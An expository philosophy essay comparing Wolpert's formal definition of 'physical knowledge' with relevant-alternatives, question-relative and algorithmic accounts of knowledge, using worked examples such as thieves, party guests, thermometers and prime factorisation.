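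Unlike Dretske, Goldman and Nozick, Lewis did not require belief in the true answer. His example was a timid student who knows the answer but has too little confidence in it to believe it. Lewis's conclusion about the always-no detective would therefore depend on what the detective has experienced. If the detective has checked only Anna's alibi, he hasn't ruled out Ben or Clara, and nobody investigating the theft may ignore those possibilities, so he doesn't know who did it. But suppose he has watched Dan carry the painting out, and still asks himself only about the innocent suspects. His questions and answers are exactly those in the table. Lewis would say that he knows Dan is the thief, but he doesn't know it under Wolpert's definition, which depends only on the questions and answers.

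Lewis's verdict seems right here. Wolpert could reply that this detective would surely answer "yes" if he asked himself about Dan, and that U should include a history in which he does. If U included such a history for every suspect, and the detective answered correctly in all of them, he would know by Wolpert's definition too. The timid student is less of a problem than he appears, because Bob in Wolpert's example only answers in his mind, to the best of his abilities. A student who would silently choose the right date from a list can meet that standard without any confidence. Lewis and Wolpert still disagree about someone whose evidence leaves only one possibility but who would not choose it even in thought.

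### When elimination identifies the answer

Sherlock Holmes held that once you eliminate the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. The philosopher Alexander Bird defended this kind of reasoning in science, and the title of *Inference to the Only Explanation* (Bird, 2007) contrasts it with the more familiar "inference to the best explanation". Peter Lipton had argued that scientists choose the "loveliest" hypothesis, roughly the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Bird replied in *Eliminative Abduction* that in the best cases scientists can eliminate every hypothesis but one, and argued that one of Lipton's own examples supports this view better than Lipton's.

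Ignaz Semmelweis's research on childbed fever in Vienna in the 1840s is an example of ruling out alternatives. In his hospital, many more women died in the ward where medical students trained than in the neighbouring ward, where midwives trained. He could rule out crowding, because the midwives' ward was more crowded, and the weather, because it was the same for both. He had women in the students' ward give birth in the position the midwives used, and this made no difference. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying matter from corpses to the women. He had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply.

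Before his colleague died, Semmelweis's list of explanations did not include the true one. If he had assumed the list was complete, he would have had to accept whichever explanation he had failed to eliminate, and he would have been wrong. Besides the refutations, elimination therefore needs the premises that there is some explanation and that it is on the list. In *Alexander Bird and the inference to the only explanation*, Silva (2015) raised a problem for realism about scientific theories, which is that there may be alternatives nobody has considered.

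A detective who clears three of four suspects can know by elimination that the fourth, Dan, is the thief only if she also knows that the thief was one of the four. If a security guard also had a key, her three correct "no" answers leave two people, and she may accuse Dan when the guard did it.

In Wolpert's framework, the list of values is complete by definition. Anyone who knew U could conclude from three "no" answers in a single history that the thief was Dan. But the list is part of our description of the device, and the device may not have access to it. Clause (ii) avoids this difficulty by requiring the device to give the "yes" itself, whether it reaches that answer by elimination or by seeing Dan with the painting.

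### Relevant alternatives and the choice of U

Wolpert's demand can be much stricter than the philosophers'. He requires correct answers in every history in U, while they consider only alternatives that are relevant, nearby or not properly ignored. Suppose U includes histories in which Oscar meets a wolf, and his setup is just the question "is it a dog?". Oscar answers wrongly about the wolf, so he fails clause (i) and, under Wolpert's definition, does not know that the dachshund is a dog. The definition has no equivalent of Goldman's restriction to things that look alike.

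Whether Henry can know that he is looking at a barn depends on whether U includes histories in which he is looking at a façade. If it does, he sometimes answers "yes" to "is it a barn?" when the answer is "no", so he fails clause (i). If it doesn't, and he recognises everything else by the road, he can know. Choosing U therefore settles the question that Goldman left open.

We can't get Goldman's pair of verdicts by adjusting the scope W. Let U contain both honest districts and districts with façades, and let W contain only histories in which Henry looks at a barn in an honest district. Henry still fails, because clause (i) applies outside W. Like the thermometer's owner without a barometer, he can't tell whether he is in the conditions under which he is reliable. Goldman did not require him to be able to tell, and Lewis said explicitly that the person herself may be unable to tell which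 possibilities we may properly ignore.

We can get round this within the formal definition. A setup can include more than a question, so we could count "asks about a barn in an honest district" as one setup and "asks about a barn among façades" as another. Henry is reliable in the honest setup, so by the definition he would know there but not among the façades, as Goldman wanted. However, Henry cannot tell which setup he is in, so Wolpert's objection to conditions that the user cannot detect applies here as much as it does to W. Definition 11 still does not exclude such conditions from a setup.

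In his example of observation, Wolpert includes in U only histories that obey the laws of physics and in which the scientist is alive and of sound mind from question to answer. She also has to observe the quantity, base her answer on the observation and believe that the answer is correct. These conditions exclude dishonest answers and, on a natural reading, hallucinations. In his example of prediction, the agent only has to exist, consider the question and give an answer that he believes is correct. Wolpert adds that any formal account of knowledge has to leave out some physically possible histories, such as those in which Bob doesn't exist.

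This does not justify leaving out façades or painted mules. They break no law of physics, and Henry exists in the histories with façades, asks his question and gets the wrong answer. If we keep every such history, almost nobody knows anything by looking, which is the sceptical conclusion that Lewis wanted to avoid. We need some other reason to remove them, and it can't be merely that the device makes mistakes in them, since almost any device would then become infallible.

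That reason could be the agent's prior knowledge, which U is meant to reflect. A visitor who already knows that the zoo doesn't paint its mules may leave painted mules out of U. But this explains how she knows about the zebras by assuming that she knows something about mules, and the definition doesn't explain how she knows that. Dretske required no such prior knowledge. For him it was enough that nobody at the zoo would in fact have painted a mule.

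The choice of U therefore records which alternatives someone treats as relevant, but doesn't determine which ones they should. The record is still useful, because two people who disagree about Henry can compare their sets of histories and find the one on which they differ. Mentioning demons also doesn't change their verdicts unless they decide to change U, whereas under Lewis's rule about attention it would. Wolpert can leave the choice of U open when he proves that every device fails to infer some variable, because the proof works for any U in which the device gives both answers.

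To say that Henry or the zoo visitor actually knows something, we need a rule for choosing U, and Lewis's rule about resemblance is a candidate. It would put façades into U when Henry drives through a district full of them, and usually leave them out elsewhere. But Lewis admitted that the rule needs an exception he could not justify in general terms. A world in which a demon deceives Henry conspicuously resembles the actual one, since all his experiences are the same in both. If that resemblance counted, U would include the demon's world, and Henry would know nothing about barns in any district.

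## Knowing as being able to answer a question

Dretske, Goldman and Lewis asked what a person's evidence excludes. Other philosophers have asked whether she could give the right answer if asked, an approach much closer to Wolpert's definition. Alan White held in *The Nature of Knowledge* (1982) that knowing something is being able to produce the right answer to a possible question. A woman can therefore know where the station is even if nobody ever asks her the way. Two years earlier, Héctor-Neri Castañeda had described knowledge as a power to answer questions correctly and argued that the questions that matter vary with the context.

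In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asked why people need the concept of knowledge. Someone up a tree can see whether a tiger is coming, and the people below need to pick out informants they can trust. Craig thought this need explains the concept. Calling someone a knower serves "to flag approved sources of information", a phrase Jonathan Schaffer quotes in *Knowing the Answer* (2007). A good informant is no use to people who can't tell that she is reliable. Wolpert's clause (i) has a similar motive. It requires correct answers throughout U because the user of a device can't tell whether she is in W.

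The ability view goes against a common distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. Stout observes in *What You Know When You Know an Answer to a Question* that knowing how seems to involve a capacity in a way that knowing a fact does not. If knowing a fact is also a capacity, we need to say which questions the knower must be able to answer.

### Goldfinches, ravens and canaries

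Suppose there is a goldfinch in the garden. Almost anyone can tell that it isn't a raven, but it may take an expert to tell that it isn't a canary, and perhaps only the homeowner can say whether it is in her garden or the neighbour's. Someone might ask whether the bird in the garden is a goldfinch or a raven, whether it is a goldfinch or a canary, or whether the goldfinch is in this garden or next door. These three questions all have the same true answer, that there is a goldfinch in the garden.

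Schaffer used this example against the usual account of knowing who, where or whether, in which knowing whether it is a goldfinch or a raven just means knowing the true answer. On that account, anyone who knows the answer to one of the three questions knows the answer to all of them, which seems false. Schaffer concluded that knowledge is a relation between a person, a fact and a question. She knows that p *as the true answer to Q*, or equivalently, that p rather than q, where q covers the other possible answers. He thought that even plain claims such as "she knows that there is a goldfinch in the garden" always involve a question, which the conversation supplies.

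He showed the same pattern with other verbs, such as "forget". Someone who left his keys on the table may have forgotten whether they are on the table or by the phone, but not whether they are on the table or in the fridge, because he remembers that they aren't in the fridge.

Maria Aloni and Paul Égré replied in *Alternative questions and knowledge attributions* (2010) that in Schaffer's problem cases the person knows only part of the answer. In another of Schaffer's examples, a viewer sees George W. Bush on television. He can't tell Bush from the comedian Will Ferrell, who impersonates him, but he can see that it isn't the singer Janet Jackson. Schaffer says that the viewer knows whether Bush or Jackson is on television. But as Aloni, Égré and de Jager (2008) point out in *Knowing whether A or B*, he knows only that it isn't Jackson. That is no more reason to say he knows whether it is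 Bush or Jackson than whether it is *Ferrell* or Jackson. They allow that he can count as knowing if he may ignore Ferrell.

The viewer is much like the always-no detective who has cleared one suspect and has others left. In Wolpert's terms, the variable is the person on television, and its values are Bush, Jackson and Ferrell. The viewer says "yes" to "is it Bush?" when he sees Ferrell, so he fails clause (i). If we remove the histories with Ferrell from U, he answers every question correctly and knows that it is Bush. Schaffer's question "Bush or Jackson?" has the same effect, while Aloni and colleagues' stricter verdict keeps the Ferrell histories in U.

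Schaffer supports his own judgement with survey evidence. He and Joshua Knobe told people about Mary, a detective who has been told of a theft at a jewellery shop. She has found Peter's fingerprints on the safe and seen him on video forcing it open, but has no other information. Peter in fact stole rubies. On a scale from 1 to 7, people tended to agree that Mary knows who stole the rubies (4.91 on average) and to disagree that she knows what Peter stole (2.62). If knowing either of these were just knowing that Peter stole the rubies, the two ratings should have been about the same.

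Steglich-Petersen, who reports these figures in *Knowing the Answer to a Loaded Question*, thinks the wording explains them. "Mary knows who stole the rubies" presupposes that someone stole the rubies, and readers tend to assume that Mary knows this too. With that knowledge, her evidence points to Peter. From "Mary knows what Peter stole", readers can assume only that she knows Peter stole something, which isn't enough for her to work out what he stole. Readers would then be rating a Mary who knows different things in each case. This explanation fits Wolpert's framework well, because U reflects what the agent already knows, and a presupposition removes the histories in which it is false.

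Wolpert's definition depends on the question in a further way that Schaffer would reject. Suppose that Sam is five feet tall. Schaffer says that how finely the question divides the heights from six feet up makes no difference to whether someone knows that Sam is under six feet, since the same heights have to be excluded either way. Suppose also that a woman can always tell whether someone is under six feet but often misjudges the heights of taller people. If the variable has only two values, "under six feet" and "six feet or more", she can know that Sam is under six feet. If we split the second value at seven feet, she will sometimes say that a man of six foot ten is over seven feet. She then fails clause (i) and no longer knows that Sam is under six feet. (This consequence of Definition 11 is not a published result.) Schaffer's view is more plausible here, because the woman's trouble with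 very tall people has no bearing on what she can see about Sam. We can avoid this result by choosing the variable with two values, but the definition doesn't require this choice.

### Who came to the party

A question such as "who came?" can have several true answers at once. Kallestrup argued in *Knowledge-wh and the Problem of Convergent Knowledge* (2009) that this gives defenders of the usual account an obvious response to Schaffer. It also leaves open how many of those answers a person has to know in order to know who came. According to Moyer and Syrett (2018), linguists seem to agree that if Mary knows who came to the party, she should be able to list everyone who came, and perhaps also identify those who did not.

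The two standard theories disagree about whether Mary must also know who didn't come. For Lauri Karttunen (1977), the meaning of a question is the set of its true answers, so Mary only has to know, of each person who came, that they came. For Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof (1982), a question divides the possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer, and knowing who came means knowing which group contains the actual situation. Mary must therefore be able to answer "yes" or "no" correctly about every candidate.

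Suppose the hosts invited Ella, Farid and Grace, and only Ella and Farid came. Paul saw both of them but went home early, so he doesn't know whether Grace came later. Rosa stayed to the end.

| | Did Ella come? | Did Farid come? | Did Grace come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | no |
| Paul | yes | yes | can't tell |
| Rosa | yes | yes | no |

Paul knows who came by Karttunen's standard. Only Rosa knows it by Groenendijk and Stokhof's.

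To apply Wolpert's definition, we let the variable be the complete list of those who came. It has eight possible values, because each of the three guests may or may not have come. The question about the true value is "Did Ella and Farid come, and nobody else?" Paul would be in the same state if Grace had come after he left, so he would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one, which means he fails clause (i). Rosa can say "yes" to this list and "no" to the other seven, including "all three came" and "only Ella came". So the clauses match the second reading. This comparison, like the one about Sam, is not a published result.

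The match depends on our choice of the complete list as the variable. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, it makes no difference whether we ask about the list or about the guests one by one. Aloni and colleagues make the same point using the question of whether Mary is French or Italian. Bob knows the answer exactly when he can correctly answer both "is Mary French?" and "is Mary Italian?", and the complete answer may be "both" or "neither". Under Wolpert's definition, however, a device that answers correctly about each guest may have no setup for a question about the list. Its three correct answers belong to different histories, and the definition doesn't require the device to combine them.

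The colour of the sky is a simpler case because only one answer can be true. Anyone who knows that the sky is blue and has only one colour can work out that it isn't green, so the two theories hardly differ about such a person. Wolpert's clauses require the "yes" and each "no" separately, rather than relying on this inference.

Other questions have several true answers, and knowing one is enough. If Sue wants an Italian newspaper, she knows where to buy one as soon as she knows of a single shop that sells them. Moyer and Syrett note that not every question can be read this way. Wolpert's definition has no direct equivalent of this reading, since a variable has exactly one value in each history. We could take the complete list of shops as the variable, but that requires Sue to know more than she needs. We could instead ask about one particular shop, but that is a different question.

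### Mistakes about the other candidates

*Non-Reducibility with Knowledge wh* (2016), by Jonathan Phillips and B. R. George, reports a series of experiments on the story of Sue's newspaper. In one version, a well-informed friend correctly tells Sue that she can buy an Italian newspaper at a shop called Newstopia. In a second version, he also tells her that PaperWorld sells them, but PaperWorld is a stationery shop. Sue knows of one suitable shop in both versions, so if only true answers matter, people should give the same verdict in both on whether she knows where to buy an Italian newspaper.

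In the first experiment, 103 people read both stories and rated "Sue knows where she can buy an Italian newspaper" from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average was 6.23 when she had made no mistake and 4.88 when she was wrong about PaperWorld. Phillips and George then added a third story, in which Sue has heard only about PaperWorld, and recruited 989 people to read one story each. Some participants rated the claim that she knew, and others rated its negation.

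| Sue's beliefs | She knows where | She doesn't know where |
|---|---|---|
| Right about Newstopia, no view about PaperWorld | 6.24 | 2.84 |
| Right about Newstopia, wrong about PaperWorld | 4.24 | 3.50 |
| Wrong about PaperWorld, no view about Newstopia | 1.97 | 5.66 |

The mistake did not make people doubt what Sue knew about Newstopia. Phillips and George gave the three stories to 161 other people. Those who read one of the first two rated whether Sue knows that she can buy an Italian newspaper *at Newstopia*. The average ratings were 5.94 without the mistake and 5.64 with it, which is not a significant difference.

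Phillips and George tested whether people had marked Sue down because her information had become less useful. They told 257 people about Bob, a local man who has beliefs about two shops. In some versions, he and Sue share no language, so he can't help her whatever he knows. In those versions, people gave similar ratings for how useful it would be for Sue to hear that Bob knows where to go, whether he was right about both shops (3.93) or only one (3.46). But their agreement that Bob knows where she can buy a newspaper still fell, from 6.63 when he was right about both to 5.21 when he was right about one.

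In a final experiment, 171 people read about three shops. Agreement fell with each additional shop that Sue was wrong about. When she was wrong about two of the three, it averaged 3.77, slightly below the middle of the scale. Phillips and George's published article, *Knowledge wh and False Beliefs* (2018), also concludes, from six experiments, that both the presence of false beliefs and their proportion matter.

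These results support part of Wolpert's definition. A false "yes" about a competing candidate counts against knowing, as clause (i) requires. But people don't seem to require a correct "no", because they gave Sue high ratings when she had no view about PaperWorld. Naming one shop is enough to answer the question about newspapers, though, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people would be as lenient with Paul, who has no view about Grace.

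The definition is also all or nothing, since one wrong answer fails clause (i), but the average ratings fall gradually. Phillips and George suggest that a person knows where to buy a newspaper if she knows of one shop and *enough* of her beliefs about the shops are true. Speakers may differ over what is enough, so the averages can fall gradually even if each speaker treats knowledge as all or nothing.

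### Programs that answer queries

The standard model of knowledge, which Solaki (2017) sets out in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, defines what a person knows by the worlds she considers possible, without any questions or answers. Wolpert objects that nothing in the formal structure of Kripke structures, "or the like", involves an agent's ability to answer questions correctly. This is true of the standard model, but other logicians had already built answering into their models, because in the standard one people know every consequence of what they know.

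In 1987 Rohit Parikh described what he called a knowledge algorithm. It has a store of data and a procedure that takes a question and a limit on resources such as time. The procedure returns an answer if it finds one within the limit, and otherwise returns "I don't know". It may also add its results to the data. Parikh gave the example of a man who doesn't know offhand how to factorise 143. Someone asks him whether 11 is prime, whether 13 is prime, and what 11 times 13 is. After doing the multiplication he can factorise 143, although nobody has told him anything.

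Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed a related idea in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). Their agent has data and an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent knows the statement if the algorithm returns "yes". The algorithm can be wrong, so they call it sound if it returns "yes" only when the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible, and "no" only when the statement is false in at least one of those worlds. A "no" from a sound algorithm therefore means that the agent's information doesn't establish the statement, whereas a "no" in Wolpert's framework means that the statement is false.

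The two definitions can differ on whether the same person knows a fact. Suppose Bob has only the note "the sky is blue" in his memory, and his algorithm only checks whether a statement is there. It returns "yes" to "the sky is blue" and "?" to "the sky is green". Halpern, Moses and Vardi would say that he knows the sky is blue, but under Wolpert's definition he does not, because he never says that it isn't green.

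Wolpert is therefore wrong if "or the like" covers these models. Solaki discusses algorithmic knowledge as an established response to the standard model's problem, and Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, lists it among the four main ones. Wolpert adds the requirement that the answer be "no" for every competing value, and he treats questions and answers as parts of the physical history. A disadvantage of the second addition is that he has to look in other histories for the ability to answer questions that nobody asks. In the algorithmic models, that ability belongs to the agent's present state, because the algorithm and its data together determine how it would answer them. Wolpert also can't easily describe Parikh's man, who learns from a series of questions, except by treating the whole series as one setup.

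Thomason also doubts whether "can answer" explains "knows", since "can" is just as hard to define. A program that picks two prime numbers at random "can" factorise a large number in one step, because it may happen to pick the right ones. Wolpert's definition excludes this program, because a device has to be right in every history in which it has the relevant setup, and U contains histories in which the random choice is wrong.

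### Right answers without confidence or understanding

Some people give right answers without seeming to believe them. In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, a French Canadian who says he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean thinks he is guessing, but he correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets some other dates right. He then remembers that he once had to learn such dates at school. Radford held that Jean knew the date all along without believing his own answer.

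Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) gave members of the public a similar story. Kate has studied hard for a history exam, and a few hours earlier she recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend. When the teacher announces that there is one minute left, she panics and can't recall it, so she decides to guess and writes "1603". Eighty-seven per cent of people said yes when asked whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, but only 37 per cent said yes when asked whether she believed it.

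David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in the same year that people had taken "believe" to mean only what Kate had consciously in mind. When they worded the question to include beliefs a person isn't thinking of, most people said that Kate did believe it. The encyclopaedia article *Knowledge and Belief* suggests that saying someone believes what she knows can be true but misleading, as when a man introduces his wife as the woman he lives with. Perhaps some participants rejected "Kate believes it" because it suggested that she didn't know.

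If Kate does know, her right answer matters more than her confidence, which favours the ability view. But in *The concept of knowledge and how to measure it*, Hunt (2003) disagrees. He thinks tests that count only correct answers are seriously deficient, and that a definition of knowledge should include how certain the test-taker is.

In his examples of observation and prediction, Wolpert requires belief, which would exclude guesses like Jean's. But Definition 11 itself requires no belief, so Jean would meet it if his "guesses" were always right.

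In an example of Keith Lehrer's, a surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him believe the right figure. He has never checked these beliefs and has no idea why he has them, but they are always accurate. One day he believes, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer denied that he knows this, because he has no reason to suppose that his beliefs about temperature are reliable. Philosophers who think reliability is enough for knowledge can reply that people know things by sight even though most of them have no idea how their eyes work.

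People's judgements about Truetemp are not very stable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) found that people were more willing to say he knows the temperature after reading about someone who clearly didn't know something, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly did. So the example is weak evidence for either side.

Definition 11 counts Truetemp as knowing the temperature if he answers questions about other temperatures just as accurately, because it has no condition about reasons or how an answer comes about. Craig's account explains why the case prompts conflicting judgements about whether he knows. Before the neighbours hear about the implant, neither they nor Truetemp has any reason to trust his answers, but afterwards the neighbours have good reason to ask him how hot it is.

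### Knowing without being able to answer

A completely paralysed witness may know who attacked her, although she can't tell anyone. Kate seems to know the date of Elizabeth's death even in moments when nothing comes to mind. If knowing were simply being able to answer, both would lose their knowledge and get it back later.

Defenders of the ability view can compare the witness to a pianist whose hands are tied. She can still play the piano in the relevant sense, because the ropes take away her opportunity but not her skill. Wolpert has a simpler reply about the witness, since in his example the answer is a state of Bob's mind and Bob never has to speak. Phillips and George's experiment with the two languages also supports the ability view. People thought it much less useful to hear that Bob "knows" when he and Sue had no common language, but the lack of a common language had no significant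 effect overall on whether they agreed that he knows.

Kate is a harder case because her difficulty is in her mind. Wolpert's device only answers yes/no questions, which helps because a student who can't recall a date may still recognise it. Kate might fail to answer "when did Elizabeth die?" but correctly answer "was it 1603?" and "was it 1605?" However, severe panic could affect these answers too.

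In that case Wolpert can appeal to other histories. (This argument applies his definition and is not a published result.) Suppose Kate answers every question about the date correctly when she is calm and guesses when she panics. A setup can include her state of mind, so let ξ use only setups in which she is calm. She then meets clause (i), as long as she would also have learned the right date if Elizabeth had died in another year. Let W be all the histories in which Elizabeth died in 1603. Kate is calm in some of them and answers correctly there, so she knows the date over W even if she is panicking in the actual history, as we wanted.

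The same argument works for a student who has never opened the book. A setup can also include what she has studied, and W includes histories in which she has learned the date and answers correctly. So she knows the date over W, even though we can say only that she could have learned it.

To exclude her, we can limit W to histories in which she has studied exactly as much as she actually has. For Kate, we also have to keep her studies fixed, but let her nerves vary. The distinction is reasonable, because being able to answer is different from being able to learn the answer. But Definition 11 treats both studies and nerves as parts of a student's setup, so whoever chooses W has to make the distinction.

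## What a system that knows a fact need not know

If Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, she died in a year divisible by seven. A student can know the date without noticing this, but the standard mathematical model of knowledge implies that anyone who knows the date also knows that the year is divisible by seven. Wolpert argues that his definition avoids this defect.

### Knowledge as what holds in every possible world

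Wolpert describes the economist Robert Aumann's version of the standard model. Like Wolpert's own framework, it starts from a set U of possible histories of the universe. An event is the set of all histories in which something is true, so "it is raining" is the set of rainy histories. The agent's information divides U into groups of histories that she can't tell apart. If u is the actual history, A(u) is the group that contains it. She knows the event E in u if every history in A(u) belongs to E (A(u) ⊆ E).

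Suppose someone rolls a die and tells a woman only whether the number is even. Her groups are then {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. If the die shows 4, her group is {2, 4, 6}, so she knows that the number is even and that it isn't 5, but not that it is 4.

Kripke structures, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke, express the same idea through a relation that links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. As Solaki explains, models of knowledge usually make this an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into groups just as Aumann's model does. These models obey five rules, together called S5:

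- Whatever the agent knows is true.
- She knows everything that is true in all worlds.
- If she knows A, and knows that A implies B, then she knows B.
- If she knows something, she knows that she knows it.
- If she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't know it.

In this model, an agent knows every consequence of what she knows, a property called logical omniscience. If E implies E′, every history in E is also in E′. So if A(u) lies inside E, it also lies inside E′, and the agent knows both. In Wolpert's example, someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and truthfully tells an agent the product. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the model implies that the agent knows the two primes even if she has no computer to find them, which Wolpert calls absurd.

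Solaki's examples are just as awkward. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had proved or refuted it when she wrote. But it is either true in every world or false in every world, so every agent in the model knows whether it is true. Many games would also be pointless, since anyone who could see the state of the game would know the winning strategy that follows from it.

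Some logicians defend the model as an idealisation, like the frictionless planes of physics, or as a standard for how people ought to reason. Solaki replies that new outside information keeps influencing real reasoning, and that there is no reason to think such reasoning ever becomes perfectly rational. She also thinks a reasonable standard could require a few steps of inference without requiring infinitely many.

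Logicians have proposed several remedies, including algorithmic knowledge and "impossible" worlds where the laws of logic fail. Wolpert thinks none of these is broadly convincing. He says that under his own definition, an agent can know A and know that A implies B without knowing B.

### Truth and contradiction

In Aumann's model the actual history always belongs to A(u), so whatever the agent knows is true. Under Definition 11, what a device knows is guaranteed to be true only under a further condition. Suppose a device knows that Γ = γ over W. By clause (ii), it answers "yes" whenever it asks about γ in W, and by clause (i) this answer is correct, so Γ = γ in those histories. But W also contains histories in which the device asks about something else, and there Γ may have another value.

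If Γ is constant on W, this can't happen, and γ is the true value throughout W. If Γ varies within W, a device can know two contradictory things. Suppose again that a woman controls a lamp. She has four setups, each occurring in just one history, and Γ is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off.

| Setup | Lamp (Γ) | Answer (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the lamp on, asks "is it on?" | on (1) | yes (1) |
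| Turns the lamp on, asks "is it off?" | on (1) | no (−1) |
| Turns the lamp off, asks "is it off?" | off (−1) | yes (1) |
| Turns the lamp off, asks "is it on?" | off (−1) | no (−1) |

Let W contain all four histories. If ξ uses the two setups in which she turns the lamp on, she knows over W, as before, that it is on. If ξ uses the other two setups, she correctly answers "yes" about "off" and "no" about "on", so she knows over the same W that it is off.

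Wolpert allows this deliberately, so that the definition covers control. The woman can put the lamp in either state and be right about it. His definition of full control requires exactly these four combinations for a yes/no variable. Any device that controls such a variable therefore knows both of its values over U, although he doesn't state this. The contradiction disappears if we limit W to histories where the lamp is on, since only the first two rows remain.

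Contradictions can also arise without control. Suppose Bob can look at the sky through either of two windows and always answers correctly. Let W contain blue skies when he uses the left window and green skies when he uses the right one. If ξ uses only the setups with the left window, Bob knows that the sky is blue over W, and if it uses only those with the right window, he knows that it is green. Bob controls nothing here, and the contradiction arises because we chose a W that pairs each window with a different color.

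For most of his rules of reasoning, Wolpert therefore assumes that the variables in the premises are constant on W. He then shows that if a device knows A, and A implies B throughout W, then B is true throughout W, though the device may not know B.

### Ten degrees but not above freezing

Wolpert's example is a thermometer that someone can set to check for ten degrees. Let W be the set of histories in which the temperature is ten degrees. In U it may also be five degrees or minus five. Wolpert describes only the setting for "is it ten degrees?", but the definition also requires a setting for the opposite question, so the table adds one.

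| Temperature | Set to "is it ten degrees?" | Set to "is it some other temperature?" | Correct answer to "is it above freezing?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (W) | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| −5 | no | yes | no |

The thermometer is always right with both settings, and at ten degrees it gives the required "yes" and "no". So, over W, it knows that the temperature is ten degrees. To know that the temperature is above freezing, it would need a setting that gives the answers in the last column. The first setting's answers differ from that column at five degrees, and the second's differ at ten and at minus five. So the thermometer does not know that the temperature is above freezing, although ten degrees is above freezing in every history.

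Wolpert adds that you and I can infer from the "yes" that the temperature is above zero, but that being able to infer this is not physical knowledge of it. He doesn't discuss one consequence of this. Suppose a woman looks at the thermometer, set to ten degrees, and asks herself whether it is above freezing. At ten degrees she sees "yes" and correctly concludes that it is. At five degrees and at minus five she sees "no", so she gives the same answer both times and is wrong once. She fails clause (i), so under Definition 11 she doesn't know that it is above freezing even when it is ten degrees and she has correctly deduced it.

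Under this definition, the woman doesn't count as knowing a conclusion she has drawn, whereas the usual complaint about logical omniscience is that people count as knowing conclusions they haven't drawn.

A system can also know "A and B" without knowing A. Imagine an alarm panel that shows "yes" if the front door and the window are both locked, and "no" otherwise. A switch makes it answer the opposite question, whether at least one of them is unlocked. When both are locked, the panel knows that the door and the window are locked. But in either setting, it shows the same answer when only the door is locked as when neither is. It can't answer questions about the door alone, so it doesn't know that the door is locked.

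Wolpert accepts results of this kind. He says physical knowledge does not fully match the ordinary meaning of "knowledge" and is better understood as a strengthened form of inference.

In the thermometer example, the device doesn't know the implication itself. "If it is ten degrees, it is above freezing" is true in every history, so it has only one value, and a variable must take at least two. Wolpert notes that the definition would have to change for a device to know a statement that is always true. He also says it is easy to construct examples in which a device knows both A and "A implies B" but not B, though he gives none.

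One such example is a machine that monitors a switch and a lamp. It has four settings, which ask:

- whether the switch is on
- whether the switch is off
- whether "if the switch is on, the lamp is lit" is true
- whether that statement is false

Like logicians, we count "if the switch is on, the lamp is lit" as true whenever the switch is off. Every combination of switch and lamp can occur with every setting, and the machine always answers correctly. When the switch is on and the lamp is lit, the machine knows that the switch is on, and it knows that if the switch is on, the lamp is lit. But it doesn't know that the lamp is lit, because none of its settings gives the right answer to "is the lamp lit?" in all histories. Anyone with both pieces of information could work out that the lamp is lit, but the machine gives only one answer in each history, so it never has both.

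### Two primes and their product

The definition does not escape omniscience in Wolpert's own opening example. (This result is not published, and neither are those below on the weaker definition and on introspection.)

Let one variable be the product that the agent hears and another be its pair of prime factors. Each product has exactly one such pair and each pair has exactly one product, so "Is the product 143?" and "Are the factors 11 and 13?" have the same correct answer in every history. Suppose a device knows the product by using a rule ξ. We can then assign to each pair of factors the setup that ξ assigns to their product. Each answer that was correct about the product is correct about the factors in the same history, so all three clauses still hold. Anyone who knows the product in this sense therefore also knows the factors, even without a computer to find them.

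The same argument works for any two variables that divide U into the same groups of histories. Wolpert calls such variables functionally equivalent, and Definition 11 doesn't distinguish between them. Which two numbers someone multiplied is a fact about physical reality, so Wolpert doesn't exclude this example when he says that physical knowledge is meant for such facts and not for mathematical systems.

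A device can know that a number's two factors are 11 and 13 without knowing that the smaller one is 11. Suppose the device can only ask questions that name a single product, such as "is the product 143?" or "is the product 187?". The smaller factor is 11 for both 143 (11 times 13) and 187 (11 times 17), but each of the device's questions gets a "no" for at least one of these numbers. So none of them can replace the question "is the smaller factor 11?". For a person, finding the factors is the harder step. Factorising a huge number may take more computing power than anyone has, but seeing which of two numbers is smaller takes no effort.

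Solaki lists seven special or weaker forms of logical omniscience. We can check each against Definition 11, merging two that amount to the same thing.

| Principle | Does physical knowledge obey it? |
|---|---|
| The agent knows everything that is true in all histories | No, since such a statement is not a variable |
| If she knows A, and A implies B, she knows B | No (the thermometer) |
| If she knows A, and A is equivalent to B, she knows B | Yes (the product and its factors) |
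| If she knows A, and knows that A implies B, she knows B | No (the switch and the lamp) |
| If she knows A and she knows B, she knows "A and B" | No |
| If she knows A, she knows "A or B" | No |

One example covers the last two rows. A machine that can only report whether the switch is on and whether the lamp is lit has no setting that always gives the right answer about whether both are on, or about whether at least one is.

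Closure under equivalence is therefore the only form of closure that holds, and which facts are equivalent depends on U. If U lacked the five-degree history, "ten degrees" and "above freezing" would be true in exactly the same histories, and Wolpert's thermometer would know both.

### A weaker definition brings closure back

Wolpert also sketches a weaker definition, under which a device that knows "A and B" would know A. A "yes" about the known value must still be correct everywhere in U, but the device's other answers need only be correct inside W.

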